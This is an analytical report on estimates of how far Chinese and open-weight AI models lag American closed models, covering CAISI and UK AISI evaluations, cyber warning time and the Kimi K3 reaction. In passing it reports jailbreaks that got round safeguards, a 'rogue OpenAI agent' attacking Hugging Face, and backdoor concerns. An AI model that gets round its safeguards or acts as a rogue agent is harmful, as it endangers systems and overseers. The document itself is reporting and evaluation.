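The mathematics tests can't show much of a gap between strong models, because the models all score above 90%. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both got 96% on PUMaC. Contamination may also contribute, since a model that has seen a benchmark's questions in training can score well without having the skill. This is harder with ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench, whose questions are not public. However, DeepSeek was also far behind on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public. So contamination can't be the whole explanation, and DeepSeek's models may be weaker at long practical tasks than at exam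 questions.

All of this could be true without DeepSeek having cheated. A company that publishes its better results and omits its worse ones will appear closer to the frontier than it is, even if every number is accurate.

Because CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, it couldn't drop a test on which DeepSeek had done well. But someone who already knows where Chinese models tend to be weak could favour those areas when choosing benchmarks, and readers have only CAISI's word for when it chose them. CAISI could remove the doubt about timing by publishing the list of benchmarks and their weights before the next Chinese model comes out.

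### From September 2025 to July 2026

CAISI's first reports on Chinese models compared their performance with that of American models but didn't give a lag in months. In September 2025, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models against four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The largest gaps were in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. In December, CAISI called Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. It trailed GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4 in cybersecurity and software but beat both on one mathematics test.

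The eight-month figure followed in May 2026. In July, CAISI published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), about an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai had released on 16 June. CAISI judged the model's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and its cybersecurity skills similar to those of Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The release dates imply lags of about six months overall and four months in cybersecurity.

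| CAISI report | Chinese model | American model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek V3.1 | None named | Not given |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | None named | Not given |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |

China's estimated lag behind the United States shrank by two months between the last two reports, but the tests also changed, so the drop may not mean that China gained ground. The benchmarks that CAISI lists for July no longer include ARC-AGI-2, on which DeepSeek V4 Pro had done especially badly, or any other test of abstract reasoning. They do include a new benchmark, ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn a known flaw in the software behind the Chrome browser into a working attack.

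The July report scores both GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on eight benchmarks. GLM-5.2 is ahead on six of them, by about 7 points in cybersecurity and by 1 or 2 points on the rest, and slightly behind on two. This is a modest improvement for a model that supposedly matches an American release four months newer. Some of the apparent gain probably comes from dropping ARC-AGI-2. Scoring both Chinese models on the same suite and comparing those lags would be a better test of whether the gap is closing.

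Z.ai rated GLM-5.2 more highly than CAISI did, placing its coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, which tests how well a model can rewrite a program in another programming language, CAISI measured 42% for GLM-5.2 and 61% for Opus 4.8. Z.ai has a stake in such comparisons. It listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, its market value rose from $7 billion to about $65 billion by mid-July, and it planned to raise more money in Shanghai.

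### What Congress has asked for

CAISI estimates the gap under instructions from Congress as well as the AI Action Plan. According to The Star's *US lawmakers move to mandate first comprehensive review of China’s AI capabilities* (2026), a spending act for fiscal 2026 gave $10 million to NIST, CAISI's parent agency, and directed it to evaluate China's frontier models and estimate the gap between American and Chinese progress.

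An instruction in a yearly spending act is a weak basis for a long series of estimates, because Congress can drop it the following year. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a House committee voted unanimously for a bill that would give CAISI a permanent legal basis and authorise $20 million a year for it until 2032. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the proposal.

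Other bills would require regular reports on China. The U.S. House of Representatives' *China AI Power Report Act* (2025) would have the Commerce Department report to Congress within 180 days and then once a year for three years. The bill's Republican and Democratic sponsors connect the reports to export controls, which they want Congress to update as China's abilities change. The U.S. Senate's *China AI Power Report Act* (2026), which Jon Husted and Mark Warner introduced in August, has the same schedule and adds the State Department.

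Both versions require a comparison between China's most important models and the most advanced American ones, covering cyberattacks, biology and the ability to speed up AI research. Neither requires a single figure for the lag in months. This is sensible, because in July the lag in cybersecurity was about two months shorter than the overall lag.

The Senate bill also calls for information on what China is doing to prevent people from losing control of autonomous AI systems, and on how Chinese developers train their models to behave as intended. In the race experiment, players responded more to this kind of information about a rival's precautions than to their own position.

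Under the Senate bill, however, the public might never see the comparison of models. The main report must be unclassified, but it may have a classified annex. The bill lists a few things that must appear in the unclassified part, including the number of AI chips China makes and how widely its technology has spread abroad. The comparison with American models isn't on that list, so officials could put it in the annex. Congress could then use the estimate when deciding on export controls without creating a headline about who is ahead, but outsiders couldn't check it.

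A draft spending bill for 2027 would require one report from the State Department. The Star quotes the bill as calling for "independent, publicly available benchmarks" to measure China's progress towards AI that can do research and improve itself. CAISI relies partly on benchmarks that outsiders cannot inspect, so the two requests would produce different kinds of evidence.

### Private tests and an interested government

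Howard Lutnick said of the September 2025 evaluation that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind," which fits some of the evidence better than the rest. In CAISI's December table, which includes the same models, DeepSeek V3.1 was far behind GPT-5 on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, scoring 40% to GPT-5's 73.5%. On MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge of many academic subjects, it nearly matched GPT-5, scoring 89.0% to GPT-5's 89.8%.

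Lutnick also said that DeepSeek's weakness showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous, but a lag in capability doesn't show that, because a model that is eight months behind may still be adequate for sorting a company's invoices. The security results in the same evaluation were better evidence. CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models.

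CAISI describes itself as part of an effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI." That gives it an interest in the result, but it is hard to say which result would suit it best. A wide gap would make the administration's policies look good, while a narrow one would help people who want stricter export controls or a larger budget for CAISI. Readers therefore can't tell whether to adjust its estimate up or down to correct for the bias.

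Outsiders can't easily check private tests. If the Commerce Department writes the questions, runs the test and announces that American companies won, a Chinese developer can reasonably ask to see the questions. Public scrutiny does find errors. Stanford HAI describes work by researchers who found faulty questions in all nine widely used benchmarks they examined. Faulty questions in a private benchmark may remain there for years. Even on public benchmarks, outsiders can't fully repeat CAISI's work, because in July it tested the leading American models with some of their safeguards switched off so that refusals wouldn't count as failures.

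The case for private tests is that a test loses its value once its questions are public. Developers train models on vast amounts of internet text, and public benchmarks end up in it, sometimes by accident. Stanford HAI mentions the accusation, which Meta disputed, that Meta trained Llama 4 on benchmark questions. It also notes that independent testers have repeatedly measured lower scores than developers reported. Private questions give developers much less opportunity to train for the test, deliberately or not.

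Several things suggest that any bias at CAISI is not large. DeepSeek did as badly on ARC-AGI-2, which comes from the private ARC Prize Foundation, as on CAISI's own PortBench. Epoch AI, which is not part of any government, found an average lag of seven months using a different mix of benchmarks. CAISI has also published results that favour Chinese developers. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was usually cheaper than a comparable American model, and that none of the publicly available attacks it tried could hijack GLM-5.2 when the model was working as an agent. In the mathematics tests for GLM-5.2, CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, even though leaving it out would have lowered the scores by 5–10%.

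These are reasons to trust the tests so far, but they don't replace an audit. CAISI could let researchers from a neutral country inspect PortBench if they promise to keep it secret, and it could publish old questions once it has written new ones. Either step would address much of the objection without showing developers the next test in advance.

### Three percent

Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, also publishes a percentage for the gap. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that this figure had averaged 10–15% over the previous year, then fallen to 9% in May and 6% in June. Bloomberg's percentages are unrelated to Stanford's, so the difference between Stanford's 2.7% in April and Bloomberg's 9% for May doesn't show that China suddenly dropped back.

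If Bloomberg Intelligence compares ordinary test scores, its percentages at least have a real zero, since a model can fail every question. But the size of the gap still depends almost entirely on the choice of test. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 Pro is 3% behind GPT-5.5 on one mathematics benchmark (97% against 100%) and 44% behind on PortBench (44% against 78%). An average over many easy tests will produce a small percentage gap, which will shrink as the tests get easier for all models, even if the lag in months stays the same.

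Chinese state media often cite small percentages. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (October 2026) opens with a gap of "around 3 percent, the lowest on record," citing Bloomberg Intelligence. It also quotes Zhang Yaqin, the founding dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua University, who puts the gap at two to three months. His estimate is close to what DeepSeek's own benchmarks implied in the spring, and well below the estimates of Epoch AI and CAISI.

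Lutnick told Americans that China was far behind, while China Daily told its readers that China had almost caught up. The warning about catch-up pushes depends on the trailing side learning how far behind it is. If Chinese officials believed China Daily's account, the other warning would apply, but they presumably have better sources.

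## A British estimate used as warning time

In July 2026, UK AISI published its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber capability, meaning skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in unpublished tests of models released between January and September 2025.

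UK AISI presented the lag as the time defenders have to prepare before attackers can get the same skill from an open-weight model, without the closed developer's controls. Nobody can recall such a model once people have copies, so defenders want to be ready before its release.

### Short tasks and long exercises

UK AISI used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, the easiest suited to a technical person who knows little about security and the hardest to an expert with over ten years' experience. The other was a set of simulated computer networks, in which a model had to carry out a long attack without human help. One of these exercises has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The researchers then matched each open-weight model to an earlier closed model that had done about as well:

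| Open-weight model | Match on short tasks | Lag | Match on long exercises | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 | 4 months | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Opus 4.5 | 5 months | Worse than Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

The two ends of the "four to seven months" range are GLM-5.2's results on different tests, not a margin of error. DeepSeek's result on the long exercises falls outside the range, but this matters little to defenders because they have to prepare for the strongest model an attacker can download.

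Small errors add up over many steps, which explains why scores differ more on long exercises but not why the lag is longer. A model that gets each of 32 steps right 98% of the time will finish 52% of its attempts, while one that manages 95% will finish only 19%. But errors add up for the older closed models too, so if GLM-5.2 were as good as Opus 4.6 at everything that matters, it would match Opus 4.6 on both tests.

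Either GLM-5.2 is weaker at something that the short tasks don't measure, or the difference is partly chance. In the 32-step exercise, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. UK AISI couldn't tell whether models stall because a particular step is too hard or because they lose track of a long plan. It treats the long exercises as weaker evidence because there are fewer of them. But its earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a similar pattern in outside data on general ability. It estimated the lag at four months on a collection of mainstream benchmarks and eight months on METR's tests, which include longer tasks.

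### What the estimate leaves out

The lag has probably shrunk since 2025, at least on short tasks, where the new figures of four and five months are below the old range. The evidence from the long exercises is less clear, because their figure of seven months is within the old range.

The result covers only cyber capability, and UK AISI warns against applying it to anything else. Epoch AI's four-month open-weight lag, by contrast, is for general ability. UK AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get their best performance. The simulated networks had no active defenders, which made them easier to attack than many real ones. This helped both open-weight and closed models, so it affects how dangerous the models look more than it affects the measured gap between them.

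The lag also doesn't account for price. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost 28 cents. An attacker with a fixed budget could afford about 45 times as many attempts with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which could make it more useful to them even though the two models scored about the same.

### From a lag to a date

The published lag describes the past, but defenders need to know how much time they have left. UK AISI cautioned that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump in cyber capability that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Events since then test how well the lag would have worked as a forecast.

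Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Adding four to seven months gives 7 August to 7 November. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and released the weights later that month.

GLM-5.3 was close to Mythos Preview in at least one important skill, building working attacks from known flaws. On ExploitBench, CAISI had measured 57% for Mythos Preview and 21% for GLM-5.2, and Z.ai reported 54% for GLM-5.3 (Baptista and Chen, Reuters). Z.ai and CAISI may have run the test differently, but Anthropic researchers reached a similar conclusion in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), writing that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived" without meaningful safeguards. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has an interest in making open-weight ones look dangerous.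 For this skill, defenders had a little under five months of warning.

They seem to have longer to prepare for complete attacks on a network. Mythos Preview had finished the 32-step exercise by April. In October, the security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of the company's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, but it trailed the leading models' results. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry also put GLM-5.3 further behind than the ExploitBench scores suggest.

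Preparation time starts when the closed model appears, not when someone publishes an estimate of the lag. By July, more than three of the four months in UK AISI's estimate had already passed, and GLM-5.3 was only weeks away. A hospital manager who read the estimate that month and counted four months from then would have wrongly expected to be safe until November.

The same mistake is possible now. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reported that the two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, had solved the institute's hardest exercise in every completed run. Counting four to seven months from that report gives April to July 2027, but the models already existed when AISI tested them, so the warning time is shorter.

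### Decisions that depend on the lag

AI companies decide who gets early access to a dangerous model and how long that access stays exclusive. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders through Project Glasswing, and Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. The sooner open-weight models catch up, the sooner such a programme has to reach the people who maintain important software. Once attackers have an equivalent open-weight model, keeping the closed one from ordinary defenders protects much less.

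Some software makers publish repaired code before they send users the update. During this delay, the code gives attackers a clue to the flaw. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could exploit the delay in several recent versions of the Firefox browser. A software maker that knows when to expect such a model can shorten the delay beforehand.

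Company boards and hospital managers decide what to spend on security. In April, British ministers wrote to business leaders about the threat from AI. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* lists their advice, which includes certification against common attacks and a free early-warning service. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, also wants security teams to use frontier models themselves. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To "Get Ahead"* reports that Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, said the government was finding flaws that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find.

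Much of this advice is the same whether the lag is four months or ten, but the figure matters most for jobs that take about that long. Suppose a hospital can replace an old records system in eight months, and a closed model that could break into it has just appeared. The hospital can finish in time if the lag is ten months, but if it is five, the hospital needs temporary protection, such as disconnecting the system from the internet. With either lag, a one-day update is worth installing at once, and a three-year replacement will be late.

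There is little evidence that the July estimate has changed any of these decisions. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview and ministers wrote their letter three months before the estimate came out. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, but Baptista and Chen connect this to the company's own assessment of the model. The case for the estimate rests on what defenders could do with it, since nobody has yet shown that they have used it.

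### From cyber defence to a national race

UK AISI's estimate was meant for defenders, and its article doesn't mention China or the United States. But GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are Chinese and the closed models in the comparison are American, so the estimate can also be read as a comparison of the two countries. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, reported that China's leading open-weight models were catching up with America's frontier systems faster than before.

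NDTV also quoted Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of the company AiEnsured, who said that the lag had fallen from ten months to four and that "soon there won't be a gap at all." He compared the longest lag in the old range with the shortest in the new one. The short end of the range fell from six months to four, and the long end from ten to seven. UK AISI had said it was uncertain whether the gap would change, and Barry's later estimate of six to seven months does not suggest that it was about to close.

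The same article reported that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had argued that the US couldn't risk slowing AI development with excessive regulation. The warning about near-parity predicts this sort of response. But Sacks was reacting to a week in which another Chinese model, Kimi K3, had dominated the news, and he might well have said the same if UK AISI had published nothing.

Other outlets stayed closer to the estimate's purpose. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* explained the preparation time and most of the estimate's limits, but its headline used only the short end of the range. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) did not name GLM-5.2 or China, but illustrated the story with a photograph of an AI conference in Shanghai.

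Journalists were already writing about a race. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) covered the argument over American leadership, and SecureWorld's *Alert* announced in its headline that GLM-5.2 had "just matched Mythos" at finding bugs. UK AISI's estimate rated GLM-5.2 lower, matching it to Opus 4.6, an older and weaker model than Mythos Preview. CAISI had published the same match for cyber capability earlier in July. So the British estimate gave the press another headline about China but gave rival governments little they couldn't already read, and it made GLM-5.2 look less impressive than some reports had.

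### Private, delayed and partial publication

UK AISI could have kept sharing its figures privately. It could then have given the NCSC and the operators of power grids or hospitals more detail than it would publish, and rivals would have learned nothing unless someone leaked the information. But thousands of organisations run vulnerable software, and a briefing that reached them all would be almost public. Private briefings would also probably leave out the volunteers who maintain open-source software that many companies depend on.

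Officials can also keep the figure private and publish only the advice. The cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, did something close to this in June with *The AI shift in cyber risk*, which told leaders: "The timeline is not years, it is months." That is enough to make a board act, and rivals learn nothing from it about who is ahead. But it doesn't help the hospital choose between an eight-month replacement and temporary protection, and outsiders can't check the evidence behind it.

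Delaying the estimate would defeat its purpose as a warning. If UK AISI had held back its July figure for three months, rivals would have learned less about the current position, but defenders would have received the figure in October, after Z.ai had released GLM-5.3. Delaying the model makes more sense. Even Z.ai's two-week delay gave its security partners some time to work with GLM-5.3 before attackers could download it.

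Defenders lose little from being given a range, because a careful defender will plan for the short end anyway. Rivals also learn less about their exact position from a range than from a single number. But a range doesn't prevent exaggeration, as Padmanabhuni's comparison shows. UK AISI could make its range more useful by specifying that about four months applies to short tasks and about seven to long attacks. A software maker worried about a single flaw would then know to plan for four months.

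In its trends report, UK AISI also gave separate results for risk areas such as cyber, chemistry and biology, without naming models or companies, and withheld the details of high-risk tests. This tells defenders which dangers are growing without ranking models or companies. However, there are so few leading open-weight developers that journalists can easily guess which one a figure describes, and Semafor's photograph shows that a story without names can still suggest a country.

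Leaving out names also hurts defenders. Because UK AISI and CAISI both named the models they tested, readers can see that the two agencies independently matched GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.6 on cyber. Security teams can also use the names to find open-weight models that might help them. Baptista and Chen report that the AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself against an attack by a rogue OpenAI agent.

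Developers may also learn from the details. UK AISI reported that GLM-5.2 stalled on long exercises, and Z.ai trained the model's successor in longer and more varied task environments. Z.ai announced the successor only weeks after the estimate, so it had probably already chosen its training methods. But a developer that hadn't noticed the weakness could have learned of it from UK AISI for free.

For most defenders, a date would be more useful than a lag. In July, UK AISI could have advised them to prepare for open-weight models with Mythos Preview's skills between August and November, and explained that this assumed the recent lag would continue. Hospital managers wouldn't have had to work out which date to count the lag from, and the advice wouldn't have ranked any country or company. But it would have been a forecast, which UK AISI declined to make, and the institute would have been publicly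 wrong if no such model appeared.

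## Kimi K3 and the claim that China had caught up

The Beijing company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Within days, analysts placed it anywhere from a few weeks to eight months behind the American frontier, and some of the press announced that the American lead was gone. The months after the release are a good period for checking whether reports of near-parity make rivals reckless. American officials and companies in both countries made some large decisions in those months, but the model itself and earlier plans explain those decisions better than any estimate of the gap does.

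### From release to alarm

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and became the largest open-weight model so far when Moonshot published its weights. Moonshot conceded in its announcement, quoted in thezvi's blog post *On Kimi K3*, that the model "still trails" Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. By scaling01's count, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish, and Fable 5 on 12.

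*Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) reports that analysts hadn't expected a Chinese model as strong as Fable 5 until early 2027. Technology shares fell on the day of Kimi K3's release, with Google's down 4.4%.

On 17 July, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave K3 a score of 57, third in its index behind Fable 5 with 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 59. Arena's voters ranked it first for front-end coding, building the parts of a website that people see. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* cited the Arena result and declared the "commanding lead" gone. The next day Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". He thought the gap had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks," according to Shen's (2026) *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi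 K3 is sparking anxiety*.

On 20 July the Chinese news site 看看新闻 opened its report, *Kimi K3冲击全球！美媒:中国抹去美国AI领先优势* (2026), with a translation of the Axios headline.

Other analysts disagreed straight away. *Chinese AI model takes US tech industry by surprise* (O'Brien, 2026) quoted the technology analyst Patrick Moorhead, who called the reaction to K3 an overreaction and compared it to the panic over DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025. thezvi estimated that K3 was at least four months behind, and more likely six. thezvi's post also cites the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who estimated a gap of about eight months based only on the quality of K3's pretraining, the first stage of training.

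### Weeks on one index, months on another

Fedasiuk's "weeks" is about right by the Artificial Analysis index. K3 scored one point higher than Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released 49 days earlier, and lower than Fable 5, which had been released 37 days earlier, so the lag was between 1.2 and 1.6 months. scaling01 made the same calculation with Epoch AI's index, where K3 fell between two older American models, and got a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months.

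The indexes differ because they emphasize different skills. By scaling01's count, 58% of the Artificial Analysis index consists of tests of agents and short coding problems, where K3 does best. Epoch AI's index gives more weight to hard mathematics, where K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old. scaling01 considers the first index a guide to everyday usefulness and the second a better guide to general ability. A company choosing a coding assistant might reasonably care more about everyday usefulness, but the claim that China had "caught up in frontier AI" is about general ability.

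Trend lines gave longer lags on both indexes, at 2.9 months on Artificial Analysis and 6.1 months on Epoch AI's. They forecast that China would overtake the United States in late 2027 on the first index but never on the second.

The lag of "weeks" also depended on which American models were on sale. The Artificial Analysis ranking didn't include Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced 100 days before K3 but had not put on general sale. Mythos Preview was almost certainly stronger than K3. If it would have beaten K3's score of 57, American developers had passed K3's level at least 3.3 months before K3, about twice the lag measured from publicly available models.

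American policy also contributed to this. Gordon reported that the US government had temporarily put export controls on Mythos and Fable after researchers at Amazon got around Fable's safeguards, and that it had initially told OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to trusted partners. Delaying an American release shortens the measured lag without any progress in China. scaling01 thought that Anthropic and OpenAI were holding back their strongest models for legal reasons, and that nobody would have been talking about a catch-up if they had released them.

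Artificial Analysis noted that Fable 5's lead at the top of the ranking had shrunk from four points to one since June, but the second-place model was OpenAI's, so even this narrowing had little to do with China.

The July version of the index combined nine tests, and a newer version combines ten. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 vs GPT-5.6 Sol* uses the newer version and gives K3 a score of 44 and GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 47. The change lowered K3's score by 13 points, as many as it had gained over its predecessor, Kimi K2.6. The gap between K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol grew from two points to three, or from about 3% of the leader's score to about 6%. Anyone who tracks the gap in percentages would think it had nearly doubled.

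### The joint assessment

On 23 July the British and American government evaluators published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They found K3 well below the leading American models at cyberattacks and above GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model in June. They also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

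The evaluators called the results preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted the model had limited them to a few tests, and K3's overall cyber score came from a single benchmark, so it was less certain than other models' scores. They did not state how many months K3 lagged.

Their tests still added new evidence, because Moonshot hadn't published any cyber results. On 18 July, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) said that in May Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, according to Axios, Moonshot had a model that rivalled Fable and GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks, which showed how quickly a lead could shrink. But those benchmarks didn't test cyber capabilities. The joint assessment did, and its results don't contradict Amodei's estimate.

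Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, posted that the assessment showed K3 "remains behind America's leading frontier AI models," and that the United States still led in frontier AI thanks to its innovators. He may have been right about AI in general, but the evaluators had tested only one area. He also left out the comparison with GLM-5.2. That comparison mattered more to anyone defending a network, because K3 was the stronger of the two and Moonshot was about to let the public download it.

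The Democratic congressman Ro Khanna used the same document to make a different point. In a letter to the Commerce Department on 13 August, he cited the document's finding about K3's safeguards and complained that CAISI had stopped publishing some of its other results (Khanna 2026).

### August to November

Later estimates of the American lead are mostly longer. In September, AP's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) quoted Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University, who called the gap "narrow and fragile" but gave no figure. On 5 October Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under Joe Biden, told an audience at Harvard that the lead was about six months. The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026) reports that he attributed it largely to better access to chips. Ylli Bajraktari, who runs a think tank on technological competition,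 agreed that America was ahead but described the race as increasingly "neck and neck."

By late November, news reports described Chinese AI companies slowing down. *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Tencent had delayed its next model and that Alibaba expected slower growth in its cloud business until 2028. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), published on 27 November, said that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

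| Date | Who | American lead | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Dario Amodei | 6 to 12 months | The most dangerous cyber capabilities |
| June | David Sacks | 6 to 9 months | Not stated |
| 18 July | Ryan Fedasiuk | "A matter of weeks" | K3's performance against released American models |
| July | scaling01 | 1.2 to 1.6 months | Artificial Analysis index |
| July | scaling01 | 4.4 to 5.3 months | Epoch AI index |
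| July | thezvi | At least 4 months, probably 6 | Benchmarks and early users' reports |
| October | Jake Sullivan | About 6 months | Not stated |
| November | Ahmed | Up to 9 months | Forecast |

The table seems to show China catching up in July and dropping back by autumn because Fedasiuk and Sullivan were measuring different things. A backward-looking lag can't grow by more than one day per day unless somebody revises the scores. If China was a month and a half behind on 16 July, it could be at most about four months behind on 5 October and six on 27 November. So Sullivan's six months can't be a later reading of the lag that Fedasiuk put at "weeks".

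On Epoch AI's index the later figures are at least possible. K3 was 5.3 months behind on the day of its release, and a lag of six months in October is an ordinary change from there. Nine months by the end of November would also be possible, if no Chinese developer had released anything better than K3 in the meantime. The reported delays make some real widening plausible, whereas most of the apparent collapse in July came from switching to a different measure. (Ahmed's nine months is an upper limit on what may happen, so it shouldn't count as a measurement at all.)

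In July, scaling01 used each company's trend on Epoch AI's index to project that Moonshot would match Mythos Preview's general ability around 23 December 2026 and that Z.ai would do so about a week later, with an uncertainty of a month or more either way. These forecasts can soon be checked against actual results.

### What Washington did

Dates help to separate the possible causes. Government actions already under way before 16 July cannot be responses to K3, and an estimate published on 18 July cannot have led anyone to sell shares on the 16th.

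The most drastic proposal was to ban advanced Chinese models in the United States. In the week after the release, Maria Curi of Axios reported that K3 had revived attempts within the Trump administration to impose a ban. The passages quoted by thezvi describe two earlier proposals. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI companies on its Entity List, which would have largely cut them off from American suppliers. The White House had also considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who worried about stifling innovation stopped both.

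So the plan already existed, and K3 gave its supporters another chance. An estimate of the lag seems to have added little. One person familiar with the discussions described a milder campaign to warn people about possible backdoors in Chinese models, and a backdoor is as worrying in a model six months behind as in one six weeks behind. Capability does matter indirectly, because there is no need to ban a model that nobody wants to use. But American companies were already learning how capable the models were by trying them.

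Limits on the government's own use of Chinese AI are older still, and they also predate K3. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, listed the departments of war, energy and commerce among those that had already blocked their employees from using it. Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, objected that the law Congress had passed in 2026 restricted only some uses of DeepSeek's models and allowed waivers.

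Export rules did get tighter. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* reported a new Commerce Department rule in November, along with efforts by American developers to stop distillation, or training one model on another's output. BFM.ru's *Reuters* (2026), a Russian report on a story by the news agency, says that the White House restricted advanced chips after a scandal involving Nvidia and its chief executive, Jensen Huang. The scandal is a more immediate explanation for the tighter rules than July's alarm, which came four months earlier.

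The United States also introduced its first controls on advanced chips for China long before the scandal, in October 2022. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reports that some experts then put the American lead at three years or more. Washington has wanted to keep chips from China whether the lead looked like years or weeks. The campaign against distillation also started before K3. Gordon wrote on the day of the release that politicians were already looking for ways to stop distillation.

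Neither of the two warnings covers this kind of response. In the race models, a leader that believes its rival is close behind can protect its position only by taking fewer precautions. A real leader can also try to slow the rival down. That may be safer than taking fewer precautions itself, but it could increase enmity, which makes every race in those models more dangerous.

### Pressure on safety

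The near-parity warning is about safety, so decisions about precautions matter most. Gordon thought K3 might lead the government to loosen controls on American models, and Axios thought K3 would make tougher safety rules harder to defend.

Some people did argue for loosening restrictions on models. Users reported that K3 had done a defensive security task that Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol refused. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, concluded that American models should be willing to do anything K3 could do. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote that people would have to think differently "without any competitive margin built in." These responses are very close to what the 2013 model predicts for a leader whose lead has vanished.

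Both were reacting to what K3 could do, though, not to an estimate of the gap. Sacks's argument requires only that one Chinese model accepts a task that one American model refuses, so it would work just as well if the Chinese model were six months behind. These social media posts show that K3 gave people a new argument against safeguards, but not that any company weakened its safeguards as a result.

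### Decisions in China and by customers

On 17 July, the day after K3's release, Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai by calling for AI to be a "symphony" of cooperation instead of a solo performance by one country. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) reports that he promised cooperation with Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia through a new international organisation. The conference is held every year, and China could hardly have planned this in a day, so if the two events were connected, Moonshot probably timed the release around the speech. O'Brien thought the timing was no coincidence.

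After K3's release, Moonshot told investors that it would list its shares in Hong Kong within six months. But it had raised $2 billion in May, and Gordon reported on the day K3 came out that the company was already preparing to list. The model's success may have brought the date forward.

Nothing here suggests that a published estimate of the gap prompted a push to catch up. The clearest changes at Chinese companies in these months were the delays at Tencent and Alibaba, which a shortage of chips explains. A company could have secretly decided to spend more, but outsiders would find it hard to tell when.

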